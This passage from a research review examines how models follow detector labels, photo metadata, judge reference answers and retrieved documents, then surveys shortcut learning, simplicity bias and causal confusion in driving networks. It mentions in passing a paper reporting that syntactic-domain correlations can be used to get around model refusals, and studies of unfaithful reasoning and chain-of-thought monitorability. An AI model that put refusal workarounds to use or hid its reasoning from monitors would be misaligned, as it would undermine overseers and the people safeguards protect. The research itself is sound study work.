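| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.9 | 49.2 | 61.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1 | 48.3 | 66.1 | 73.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8 | 47.5 | 64.4 | 56.8 |
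| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3 | 44.1 | 57.6 | 48.3 |

The ten models averaged 56% accuracy on the edited pictures without the detector, 66% when its result came first and 64% when it came after an answer. The detector removed roughly a fifth of the errors. With only 118 pictures, a change of a few points in a single model could be noise.

Letting three models crop, brighten or otherwise process the images helped little, and none gained more than five points. In one case, a model cropped an image to the tail of an aeroplane. The crop clearly showed that the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the back, was missing, but the model attributed its absence to the cropping. Extra reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2 either. It was right 65% of the time with no reasoning and 58% at the highest setting, a difference that could be due to chance.

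Guo and colleagues conclude that the models are convinced the missing part is there. But the message gave the models a reason to doubt the detector's result. "Undetected, low confidence" can mean that the detector gave the part's presence a low score, as Guo and colleagues intended, or that the result was uncertain.

Real detectors are also unreliable on these pictures. At its default setting, the open detector OWLv2 found nothing in 84% of the edited pictures, where the part was missing, but also in 53% of the originals, where it was present. That result is therefore only 1.6 times as likely when the part is missing as when it is present. A model that was 80% sure of seeing the part should still be just over 70% sure after the detector finds nothing. For YOLOE, another detector, the ratio is about 1.06, although its default threshold may suit these pictures badly. The simulated detector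 was perfect, but the message, as Guo and colleagues describe it, included no accuracy figure.

### Being able to see and being sure of seeing

A model could get nearly the same score on the original pictures without looking at them, by assuming that aeroplanes have engines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the part as visible in 98% of the original pictures, and also in 56% of those from which it had been removed. Unaided accuracy on ordinary pictures therefore overstates what a model perceives whenever the usual answer is also the right one, so an experimenter who wants to measure perception needs cases in which the usual answer is wrong.

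A model may fail to detect that it cannot see something. If it mistakes an expectation for a perception, it may overrule a specialist on the attributes where it most needs one.

*MissingBench-Verified* fits this account but doesn't prove it, because Guo and colleagues did not measure the models' confidence. The models' choice between "clearly visible" and "hard to see" is a rough indication of it. On the edited pictures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "hard to see" in 40% of cases and "clearly visible" in 16%, while Qwen 3.5 Flash chose "clearly visible" in 52% and "hard to see" in under 1%. Qwen gained slightly more from the detector in both positions, although Claude should have yielded more if expressed certainty decided how far a model yields.

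The conditions were reversed in the Visual Genome experiment by Liu and colleagues. The object was present and probably easy to see, but the detector's message was false and the model accepted it. In both experiments the detector's message was negative, and the models often misjudged whether to believe it.

The models' confidence alone is unlikely to explain both results, unless the model in the Visual Genome experiment had low confidence about ordinary objects. The two experiments also used different models and wording. One message reported plainly that the detector had found no such object, while the other included a low confidence score. Liu and colleagues asked about whole everyday objects, on which a detector deserves more trust than on drain holes and stabilisers, and they took a yes-or-no answer without letting the model reason first. Any of these differences could matter. Guo and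 colleagues also never sent a false "undetected" message about an original picture, so their experiment cannot show whether the models that improved were using the detector's result or just became more likely to answer "not visible".

### Location data in photo files

A digital photo usually contains EXIF data, a set of fields that can include the time and GPS coordinates of the shot. A model that receives only the pixels doesn't get these fields, but an agent that can run code can read them. The agent then has a precise recorded location in text, which the scene in the photo may contradict.

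The best-known test of such a conflict is a single informal match in 2025 of GeoGuessr, a game in which players locate street-level photographs. Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player, played five rounds against OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers and can use tools. He reports in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 identified all five countries and twice guessed within a few hundred metres of the location. The programmer Simon Willison adds in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that Patterson made the better guess in three of the five rounds, although o3 narrowly won on points.

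Patterson also put false GPS coordinates into image files and reminded o3 to read them with Python. In the case Willison quotes, o3 found that the coordinates were for suburban Bangkok and rejected them because the photo clearly showed a coffee-growing region in the Andes. Patterson concluded that false EXIF data doesn't mislead the model. Hasnain (2025), in a post also called *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, quotes this conclusion and Patterson's remark that he based his estimate of o3's skill on about 20 rounds of his own.

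The capability-dependent rule predicts this result, since o3 was good at the task without the coordinates and could check them against the landscape. But this is an anecdote from one tester, and no published follow-up count gives a follow rate. The reminder to read the tags may also have led o3 to examine them.

The false location was also very far from the true one. Coordinates in the next valley would be a harder test, because o3 could recognise the Andes and still be unable to tell one valley from another. If the rule holds, o3 should reject coordinates on the wrong continent but accept those in the wrong valley. An experimenter could test this by placing the false coordinates at several distances from the true location and comparing how often o3 follows them at each distance with how precisely it locates the same photo without them.

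Later studies of photo location cover parts of this question. *Where on Earth?* (2025) is a benchmark that removes EXIF data, so it measures only how well models locate photos without it. *GEO-Detective* (2025) examines ways to stop GPT-4o from working out where a photo was taken. Forged EXIF data had almost no effect, but a false place name written onto the picture, such as "Beijing, China" on a photo of Paris, did mislead the model. If GPT-4o received only the pixels and never read the forged fields, the EXIF result is not evidence that it resists false metadata.

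*GeoContext* (2026), a controlled study with street-level images, finds that vision-language models rely on user-provided location information and confirm false location claims. A user's statement is not a specialist signal, so these failures are closer to sycophancy. Still, they suggest that o3's rejection of the Bangkok coordinates may not be typical of how models treat location claims.

EXIF coordinates look like instrument readings, and many are accurate. But *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) classes ordinary EXIF data as insecure and describes how an attacker could change the date of a genuine photo to present an old event as current. The false date would appear in software that reads EXIF data, but not in software that displays only watermarks and secured provenance records. An agent that reads these fields would also receive the false date. Dates may be a bigger risk than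 locations, because a photo seldom reveals when it was taken. Under the capability-dependent rule, models should therefore accept false dates easily. Patterson's test, *GEO-Detective* and *GeoContext* all concern location, so they don't test this prediction.

### Reference answers for language-model judges

Developers often use a language model to grade another model's answers. The judge receives the question and the answer, and sometimes a reference answer that is supposed to be correct. It can check the reference only by working out the solution itself.

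In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured whether judges could do this on each question. Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions on business and finance, with full solutions. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three experts graded each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the six models then acted as judges. Because the experts had graded the judges' own answers, the team knew which questions each judge could answer by itself, which is more detailed than knowing its average unaided accuracy.

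The team measured agreement between judges and experts with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table shows the results when a judge had to choose the correct answer from a pair.

| Judge | No reference, could answer | No reference, could not answer | Human reference, could answer | Human reference, could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
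| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on the questions it could not answer. Those questions may also have been harder to grade for other reasons, but a correct reference restored most of the lost agreement. The judges could therefore usually recognise a correct answer when they had a reference to compare it with. Even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with a human reference than GPT-4o could without one.

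A reference that the judge wrote for itself was much less useful. On questions GPT-4o could not answer, using its own reference lowered its agreement with the experts from 0.30 to 0.16, presumably because the reference was wrong and made GPT-4o rely more on its own mistake.

These results show that grading ability depends on answering ability. They don't show that judges copy only what they cannot check, because the references in the table were correct. To test this, Krumdick and colleagues had people edit the human references to reach a wrong final answer while keeping the same style. They used these false references on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and reported the results across all five judges.

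On questions that the judges could answer themselves, agreement with the experts fell from 0.56 without a reference to 0.22 with a false one. On questions they could not answer, it hardly changed, from 0.22 to 0.24. Judges therefore followed false references even when they could have answered correctly without them. But agreement on the second group of questions was already low and had little room to fall, so the larger drop on the first group does not mean that judges who can answer a question follow false references more often than those who can't.

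Random references taken from other questions did much less harm to the able judges, with an agreement of 0.47. A judge can easily detect that a solution about leases is irrelevant to a question about bonds, but it has to do the calculation to find a wrong number in a relevant solution.

The judges were also partly obeying instructions when they followed a false reference. Krumdick and colleagues point out that a judge asked to grade against a reference should mark nearly every answer wrong if the reference is wrong. A judge that did so consistently when grading answers one at a time would have a κ of about 0. The observed κ was 0.22, so the judges still accepted correct answers more often than incorrect ones. They found some cases in which a judge noticed the mistake and overruled the reference, but most departures from the reference were reasoning errors, such as claiming that an answer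 matched when it did not. Correct answers may have been easier to mistake for a match because the false references closely resembled correct solutions.

Reference answers can also be wrong by accident. GPT-4 wrote the 40 references that come with MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and when the team checked them, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

### Retrieved documents

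Unlike a reference answer, a retrieved document usually comes with no instruction to grade by it. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches for text relevant to a question and adds it to the prompt, so the model can use facts it did not learn in training. The model can check these facts only against its memory. Unaided ability in this case therefore means the knowledge a model can report without the document, not perception.

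In *ClashEval*, an influential early study, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested what language models do when a retrieved document contradicts their memory. They wrote over 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, and asked six models to answer them from memory. They then supplied a document in which they had changed the answer by varying amounts. For example, they changed numbers by up to a factor of ten in either direction, and replaced names with anything from a slight misspelling to an obvious joke.

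The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer in the two situations where only one source was right.

| Model | Memory right, document false (%) | Memory wrong, document right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 90.1 |

All six models followed the document less often when they already knew the answer. Knowledge may explain only part of this gap, because the documents in the first column were also false and sometimes absurd. The models' ranking did not match their general ability. GPT-4o was among the strongest models of its time, but it gave up correct answers almost twice as often as Claude Opus.

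Wu and colleagues also related the choice to the model's confidence, measured as the average probability it had assigned to the words of its first answer. They could do this only for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. When confidence was ten percentage points higher, the model adopted the document's answer 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject (slopes of −0.1 to −0.45).

Confidence therefore matters, but less than it would for a model that always sided with the more reliable source. Such a model would switch much more abruptly at the break-even point. Going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the rate by 45 points with the steepest slope and by only 10 with the shallowest.

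Models also adopted a document's wrong answer less often the further it was from their own. This may be why o3 succeeded with the Bangkok coordinates, since a location on the wrong continent resembles the crudest errors in *ClashEval*. A wrong-label test with absurd labels will therefore underestimate how often a model accepts plausible false ones.

Wu and colleagues compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document and kept the answer with the higher probability, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. This raw comparison is unfair because probabilities are distributed very differently for the two kinds of answer. Comparing percentiles instead raised accuracy to 75.4%, but GPT-4o more often kept its own wrong answer when the document was right (8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%).

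As with an explicit classifier label, high confidence in an answer taken from a document may only mean that the document was clear.

Research from 2025 and 2026 confirms that models misjudge such conflicts, but doesn't support a general bias towards supplied text. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 too often abandoned its answers when another model advised otherwise, much as GPT-4o did when given false documents. In other tests, models held on to what they had learned. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, MMKC-Bench, in which multimodal models usually noticed a conflict but tended to favour internal knowledge over external evidence. They also cite 2026 work by Cheng, Pan and Amiri, who found that no existing method reliably resolves conflicts between a tool's output and a model's memory. In Guo and colleagues' own experiment with missing parts, newer models such as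 GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept many of their mistaken answers despite correct evidence.

### Which cases depend on capability

To show that capability governs copying, an experiment has to compare attributes or questions that a model can determine by itself with ones it cannot, while keeping the false claim equally plausible. *ClashEval* comes closest. Its models adopted the false claim less often when they were more confident in their first answer. This effect is gradual, and the paper shows it only for knowledge. The models still gave up a large share of the answers they had known, so their copying was not limited to what they could not determine.

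*No Free Labels* shows that judges most need a correct reference on questions they cannot answer themselves. But false references made their grading much worse even on questions they could answer, which is evidence that the judges deferred partly to the reference and partly to the grading instructions.

The Visual Genome experiment shows only that the model deferred to the detector. It accepted a false detector message about objects it could probably see, and the experiment had no set of harder objects for comparison. The 43 changed answers among the agent's tool calls are too uncertain to show even deference. The rejection of the Bangkok coordinates is consistent with deference that depends on capability, but it is equally consistent with a general distrust of implausible metadata.

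In *MissingBench-Verified*, models often kept their own answer when their perception was poor and the detector was right. This fits neither pattern, and a model that copies what it cannot determine would have accepted the detector's result. For models that keep their own answer in these cases, knowing where their perception is unreliable would matter as much as perceiving better.

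## How training favours the cue that is easiest to extract

Researchers studied neural networks that rely on easy cues long before developers began adding classifier labels to prompts. They examined how training settles on one decision rule when several would fit the examples. Their work explains why a network may never learn to use harder evidence, and part of this explanation applies to models that copy a specialist's label.

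### Rules that an ordinary test cannot tell apart

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues give the standard account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the object, because it had learned to use the objects' position rather than their appearance.

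At least three rules solve the original task. A network could use the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. An ordinary test set is a random part of the same data, so it contains the same correlations as the training set. All three rules score high on it, and making it larger doesn't reveal which one the network learned.

Only pictures on which the rules disagree can distinguish between the rules. For example, counting white pixels stops working if the experimenter varies the objects' sizes at random. A wrong-label test does the same for specialist signals by making the label disagree with the recording.

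Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by how far they generalise. Some rules fit only the training examples. Shortcuts also work on new examples from the same source, but fail when the data change systematically. The intended rule works in both cases. Nothing in the training data identifies the intended rule, which depends on what the designer wanted.

Real data contain many cues that are easy to extract but unreliable. For example, cows usually stand on grass in photographs, so a network may learn to identify them by the grass and fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

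### Why networks settle on the simple cue

According to Geirhos and colleagues, a network's architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method determine which rule is easiest to learn. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, so it could not have used position to tell stars from moons. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, does little to make a network keep learning once it has found a simple predictor. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimisation method, also tends towards simple functions, which is known as simplicity bias.

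Simplicity bias was a popular explanation for why large networks generalise well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also do harm. In the paper, one cue is simpler than another if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best accuracy from it.

In one of Shah and colleagues' datasets, each example had 50 features. One feature separated the two classes perfectly with a single threshold. The other 49 also separated them perfectly, but each needed four thresholds because the classes alternated in five bands along it. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled the values of some features across examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect on its predictions, even in a version with 249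 complex features.

The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100% accuracy with the complex ones. In a similar test with images, each image showed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

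In another dataset, the networks ignored the complex features even though these were more reliable. The simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and each complex one allowed 100%, but the trained networks scored only 94% to 95% on new examples. They scored 98% to nearly 100% on the training data, which isn't possible with the simple feature alone, so they had probably memorised most of the examples that the simple feature gets wrong. That would have left few training errors to push them towards the complex features.

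These datasets are artificial, and the effect may be weaker elsewhere. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because features had no general definition. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews evidence that the bias often improves generalisation and argues that its role differs between image tasks.

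Transformers, the architecture behind language models, show a milder bias towards simple patterns. According to research summarised in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), deep transformers typically learn patterns that involve few inputs before patterns that involve many. A network that learns simple patterns first can still learn complex ones later, but Shah's networks didn't.

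### Predictive cues and available cues

The networks used a cue that was less reliable but easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these two properties predictivity, which is how often the cue alone gives the correct label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input.

They generated data from two hidden quantities, a core cue and a shortcut cue, and varied the two properties separately. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied it by a larger number before mixing both cues into a 100-number input. In other experiments, they made the core cue harder to extract by passing it through additional layers of random nonlinear transformations.

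Some reliance on a less predictive cue is correct, because it still carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data:

shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best classifier's reliance on the shortcut

Reliance here means how closely a network's answers match the shortcut cue, minus how closely they match the core cue. When the core cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut was right 85% of the time but had 64 times the scale, the networks relied too much on the shortcut. This bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little of it, but adding one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

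Photographs gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network, ResNet-18, on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds. The type of bird was 99% predictive of the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with a mismatched background fell much more than it would for the best possible classifier. Making the background smaller or removing its colour improved accuracy on these birds, which suggests availability was part of the cause.

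Predictivity is easy to measure, but availability has no agreed definition. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which adopts both terms, notes that Shah and colleagues counted the pieces of a decision boundary, while Hermann and Lampinen, in earlier work, tested which features a linear probe could read from an untrained network. The 2026 paper uses a third measure, the number of bits that a network has to combine. It is important to measure availability before training, or from the data alone, because the theory would be circular if "available" just meant "the cue that networks end up using".

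### A worked example with two cues

A small calculation shows how availability can outweigh predictivity early in training. A logistic model adds up weighted cues and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose its weights start at zero and it receives two cues. The core cue has the value ±0.3, and its sign matches the label 95% of the time, while the easy cue has the value ±1, and its sign matches 85% of the time.

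The first gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the average product of the cue and the label, which is 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.27 for the core cue and 1 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.70 for the easy one. A cue's contribution to the output is its weight times its size, so the contributions are in the ratio 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.081 to 1 × 0.70 = 0.70. The easy cue therefore contributes about 8.6 times as much as the core cue, even though it is less reliable.

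A cue's scale affects both how fast the model learns its weight and how much that weight changes the output. A cue with 0.3 times the scale therefore starts with its influence multiplied by 0.3² = 0.09, and its higher reliability can't make up for that at this stage.

Further training reverses the order. The table assumes that the cues' errors are independent, that the model trains on the whole distribution at each step, and that the learning rate is 1.

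| Gradient steps | Core cue's contribution | Easy cue's contribution | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 85 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 1.49 | 85 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 85 |
| Fully trained | 2.94 | 1.73 | 95 |

When the cues conflict, the model follows the cue that contributes more. Its accuracy therefore stays at 85% until the core cue overtakes the easy one after roughly 90 steps, and then jumps to 95%. The final contributions are log(0.95/0.05) for the core cue and log(0.85/0.15) for the easy one, which depend only on how reliable the cues are. This fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear models show little bias.

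The reversal may not happen if training stops too early or includes a penalty on large weights. The penalty hurts the core cue more, because its final weight has to be 9.8 to make up for its small scale, compared with 1.7 for the easy cue.

Hidden layers can also prevent it. For wide networks with one hidden ReLU layer, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule that the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger a·μ, where a is the cue's scale and μ rises with its predictivity. For normally distributed cues, μ is 1.64 for the core cue, at 95% predictivity, and 1.04 for the easy cue, at 85%, so the easy cue leads once its scale is more than 1.59 times the core cue's. In the example, its scale is 3.3 times as large. The rule indicates which cue leads but not by how much, and the example's cues are two-valued, unlike those in the derivation.

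More data may also help a model learn the core cue. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which means minimising the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the labels. A more complex rule reduces this total only if it shortens the corrections by more than the length it adds.

With the reliabilities from the example, encoding each label takes about 0.61 bits using only the easy cue and 0.29 bits using only the core cue. If the core rule took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would give a shorter total encoding after about 3,100 examples. Marty and colleagues found that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved between features in the order this theory predicts.

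Geirhos and colleagues had argued that larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts. The two positions are compatible, because replacing a shortcut saves corrections only if the shortcut has exceptions. In the stars-and-moons data, position predicted the object perfectly, so the shape rule would save no corrections however many pictures there were.

### Inputs that a network learns at different speeds

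The cues can also be in different inputs, such as sound and text. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* that a network trained on two inputs together comes to rely on the one it learns from faster and makes little further progress with the other. They call this greedy learning.

Their networks had one branch for each input, with connections between the branches. To measure how much a branch depended on the other input, they replaced the information from that input with its average and recorded the relative loss of accuracy. A hand-gesture network relied almost entirely on depth. Its colour-video branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth input, while its depth branch lost 1% without the colour video.

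In the same study, many networks trained on two identical copies of one input relied mainly on one copy, but neither copy was consistently favoured across repeated runs. When the two inputs were different, networks tended to favour the same one each time. This supports the idea that a difference between the inputs determines which one a network favours, although joint training can produce an imbalance even when the inputs are identical.

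Wu and colleagues then tried to correct the imbalance during training. They tracked how quickly the network was learning from each input, and when the gap became too large, they added updates that made it learn from the slower one. The table shows accuracy on the test data.

| Task | Best single input (%) | Joint training (%) | With rebalancing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, coloured and grey | 99.1 | 45.3 | 91.0 |
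| Three-dimensional objects, front and rear views | 89.3 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Hand gestures, colour and depth | 77.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 |

Greedy learning did the most damage on the digit task. The colour of one image was a strong clue to the digit in the training data but not in the test data. A network given only the grey images was almost perfectly accurate, and adding the coloured ones cut its accuracy by more than half. On the other two tasks, joint training beat the best single input, and rebalancing improved accuracy by about a point or less. A network can therefore rely very unevenly on its inputs without losing much accuracy, as long as the favoured input stays reliable.

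If a developer trained a speech judge on recordings together with a classifier's emotion labels, the judge would probably learn to use the label sooner than the audio, since the label is a single word that names the answer. It might then hardly learn to recognise emotion from the voice. Wu and colleagues didn't test this kind of input, so this is an extrapolation.

### Where the comparison with a specialist's label holds

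In both cases, the intended evidence is hard to extract, and the model relies on easier evidence instead. Hermann and colleagues would call a label that names the emotion far more "available" than the voice.

But a specialist's label is usually valid evidence, unlike the grass behind a cow. In the emotion test by Park and colleagues, the label was both the more available and the more predictive cue.

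The stars-and-moons network also differs in storing the link between cue and answer in its weights, so its users could change that link only by retraining the network or altering the pictures. In a newer example, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models learn correlations between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its subject area, and that these correlations can be used to get around a model's refusals. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because their training data could not be confirmed.

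A judge can follow a classifier's label without having learned any correlation between that classifier and the right answers, because the answer is written in the label. Deleting the label from the prompt removes its influence. The judge's general readiness to accept written statements must still come from its weights, so training matters here too, but it teaches something much less specific than such a correlation.

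Simplicity bias can explain why a model has poor unaided accuracy on emotion, but not why it accepts false text about something it already recognises, which is the failure in many wrong-label tests. The networks in Shah's experiments never learned to use the complex features. In the gender trials by Banerjee and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio had learned to recognise a speaker's gender almost perfectly, but it still repeated a false statement about it.

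The theory of shortcut learning also doesn't predict that capability protects a model. GoogLeNet was able to learn the photographs but didn't use them when digits were present. The capability-dependent rule would predict the opposite if it applied here, but it concerns abilities that a model already has when it is given the label, and GoogLeNet was still learning. The result therefore doesn't contradict the rule, but the theory doesn't support the capability-dependent part of the claim either.

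### Prompt shortcuts and model size

Models can also pick up a spurious cue from the prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave language models four labelled examples, such as positive and negative film reviews, followed by a new text to classify. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the examples with one label. They then added the same trigger to test texts with the other label and measured how far accuracy dropped.

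Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use such shortcuts. They tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, an open model family from Meta. The table averages the published OPT results over their four classification datasets.

| OPT model, parameters | Accuracy without triggers (%) | Drop with word trigger (points) | Drop with sentence trigger (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
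| 1.3 billion | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

The evidence for a trend with model size is weak. With the word trigger, only the largest model stands out, and with the sentence trigger, size makes almost no difference. On product reviews with the sentence trigger, the largest model even had the smallest drop, 34.6 points compared with 49 to 59 for the others. The larger GPT-2 lost far more accuracy than the smaller one with the word trigger, but the smaller one was at chance even without triggers, so it had hardly learned the task from the examples.

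Following the trigger was also a reasonable reading of the prompt. The trigger appeared with only one label, so "classify by the trigger" fitted the four examples as well as "classify by the sentiment". A larger model may be better at finding patterns in a prompt, including unintended ones.

Later studies don't support a general rule that larger models rely more on cues. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that, among models that reason in writing before answering, the larger models in a family kept their original answer more often after a cue was added.

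Reasoning ability doesn't reliably protect a model from shortcuts. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that examples in the prompt were not enough to prevent them, and suggested that step-by-step reasoning might help. But in *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025), phrases that only look like reasoning, such as "wait, let me think", misled reasoning models more than standard ones. The effect was largest on subjective tasks, where a model has less to check the answer against.

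*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) edited the steps in models' written reasoning and measured how often the answer followed the edit. Among 25 models, larger ones followed the edited steps more often, up to a limit. But capability mattered more than size on this measure. Reliance was almost perfectly correlated with how accurately the models carried out individual steps (r = 0.99), and three models of similar capability with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters relied on their steps about equally. A model is usually right to follow its own steps, so the result may not apply to false labels.

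The capability-dependent shortcut concerns a model's ability to judge one attribute, not its general capability. Gemini-3-Flash is a strong general model, but it recognised only 47% of the emotions in the speech audit. A larger model may be better at using whatever is in a prompt but no better at recognising emotion, in which case its follow rate could rise. If it is also better at recognising emotion, the rule predicts a lower follow rate. Tang's experiment can't separate these effects, because the largest OPT model was both the most capable overall and the most accurate at the task. A clearer test would compare models of different sizes that have the same unaided accuracy on the attribute.

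### What might teach a model to trust labels

It is not yet known which training data teaches language models to trust classifier labels. One possibility is that captions, metadata and annotations in the training text are mostly accurate, so a model learns that explicit statements about an input tend to be true. Fine-tuning on tasks that require answers from supplied documents could strengthen the model's trust in such statements.

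Another conjecture is that training with tools produces the capability-dependent pattern directly. If a developer rewards a model only for correct final answers, the model gets the most reward by relying on whichever is more accurate, the tool or its own perception. The resulting pattern would depend on the tools and attributes in the training data.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) tests the related question of when an agent learns to call a tool because of an irrelevant cue. The experimenters trained an agent by reinforcement learning on factual questions and mathematics problems. In one version, the factual questions included a cue associated with searching, such as a tag that looks like a web index number. When the cue later appeared on mathematics problems, the agent made many more unnecessary searches. The paper's measure of these searches rose by 19.9 on one test and 39.2 on another.

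In the reverse version, cues associated with code appeared on mathematics problems in training. On one set of factual questions, these cues caused the agent to use code unnecessarily in almost no cases, although the training data was equally imbalanced. During training, the agent had improved steadily on the factual questions but hardly at all on the mathematics. A model may therefore learn to rely on a cue mainly when the cue accompanies something the model is successfully learning. However, the experiment tested whether the agent called a tool, not whether it believed the result.

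A second experiment shows that training can teach a model to skip work selectively, where a shortcut is available. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems of the form (a − b) × c, with the intermediate result written out. For some values of c, the answer depends little or not at all on a − b. If c is zero, the answer is always zero. The models skipped the intermediate step more often on these problems. This resembles selective copying, except that the shortcut here always gives the right answer, while a classifier's label is sometimes wrong.

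## Auxiliary inputs that replaced perception in driving, robotics and medical imaging

Developers of driving software and robots often add an extra input to make the task easier. Researchers have found that some of these systems rely mainly on this input and make little use of their cameras. Medical classifiers and general image encoders similarly rely on cues within the image itself.

### Brake lights and copied actions

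In imitation learning, a network learns to control a car or a robot by predicting what an expert did in recorded demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses a thought experiment to show how extra information can make a network drive worse. Two networks learn from the same pictures of the windscreen and dashboard, but the dashboard is masked for one of them. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network that sees the light learns to brake when the light is on, rather than when there are pedestrians ahead.

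Training favours this rule because it makes few errors on recorded driving. Suppose a one-minute recording has ten frames per second, and the driver brakes three times for two seconds each. In every frame, the light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. "Brake if the light is on" is then wrong only in the first frame each time the driver brakes and the first frame after the driver stops braking. That makes 6 errors in 600 frames, or 99% accuracy. But on the road, the light responds to the network's own braking. The light is off at the start, so the network doesn't brake, which keeps the light off, and the network never brakes.

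Testing the network on more recordings wouldn't reveal the problem, because a human driver operates the light in those too. The failure appears only when the network's own actions determine its next inputs.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on standard control problems and three Atari games, rather than on the brake-light car itself. They added the previous action to the network's input, which in the games meant showing it as a small number on the screen. All the networks, with or without this addition, predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. When they acted on their own, the networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the network that saw the number played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

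de Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V with and without the car's past positions. The past positions improved predictions on held-out recordings (a perplexity of 0.834, compared with 0.989, where lower is better). In actual driving, however, the networks that had them needed 2.94 interventions on average instead of 1.30 and had 6.49 collisions instead of 3.38, with wide variation in both counts.

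Past positions contain useful information, such as the car's speed, but they also do harm because they reveal what the driver was just doing, which is usually what the driver does next.

### Planning a path from the car's own speed

A planner in an automated car predicts the path the car should take over the next few seconds. Researchers often test planners on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives, by measuring how far the planned path is from the human driver's. Many planners get their information about the road and other traffic from cameras, and also receive the car's own motion data, such as speed, acceleration and turning. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined how much these planners use the cameras.

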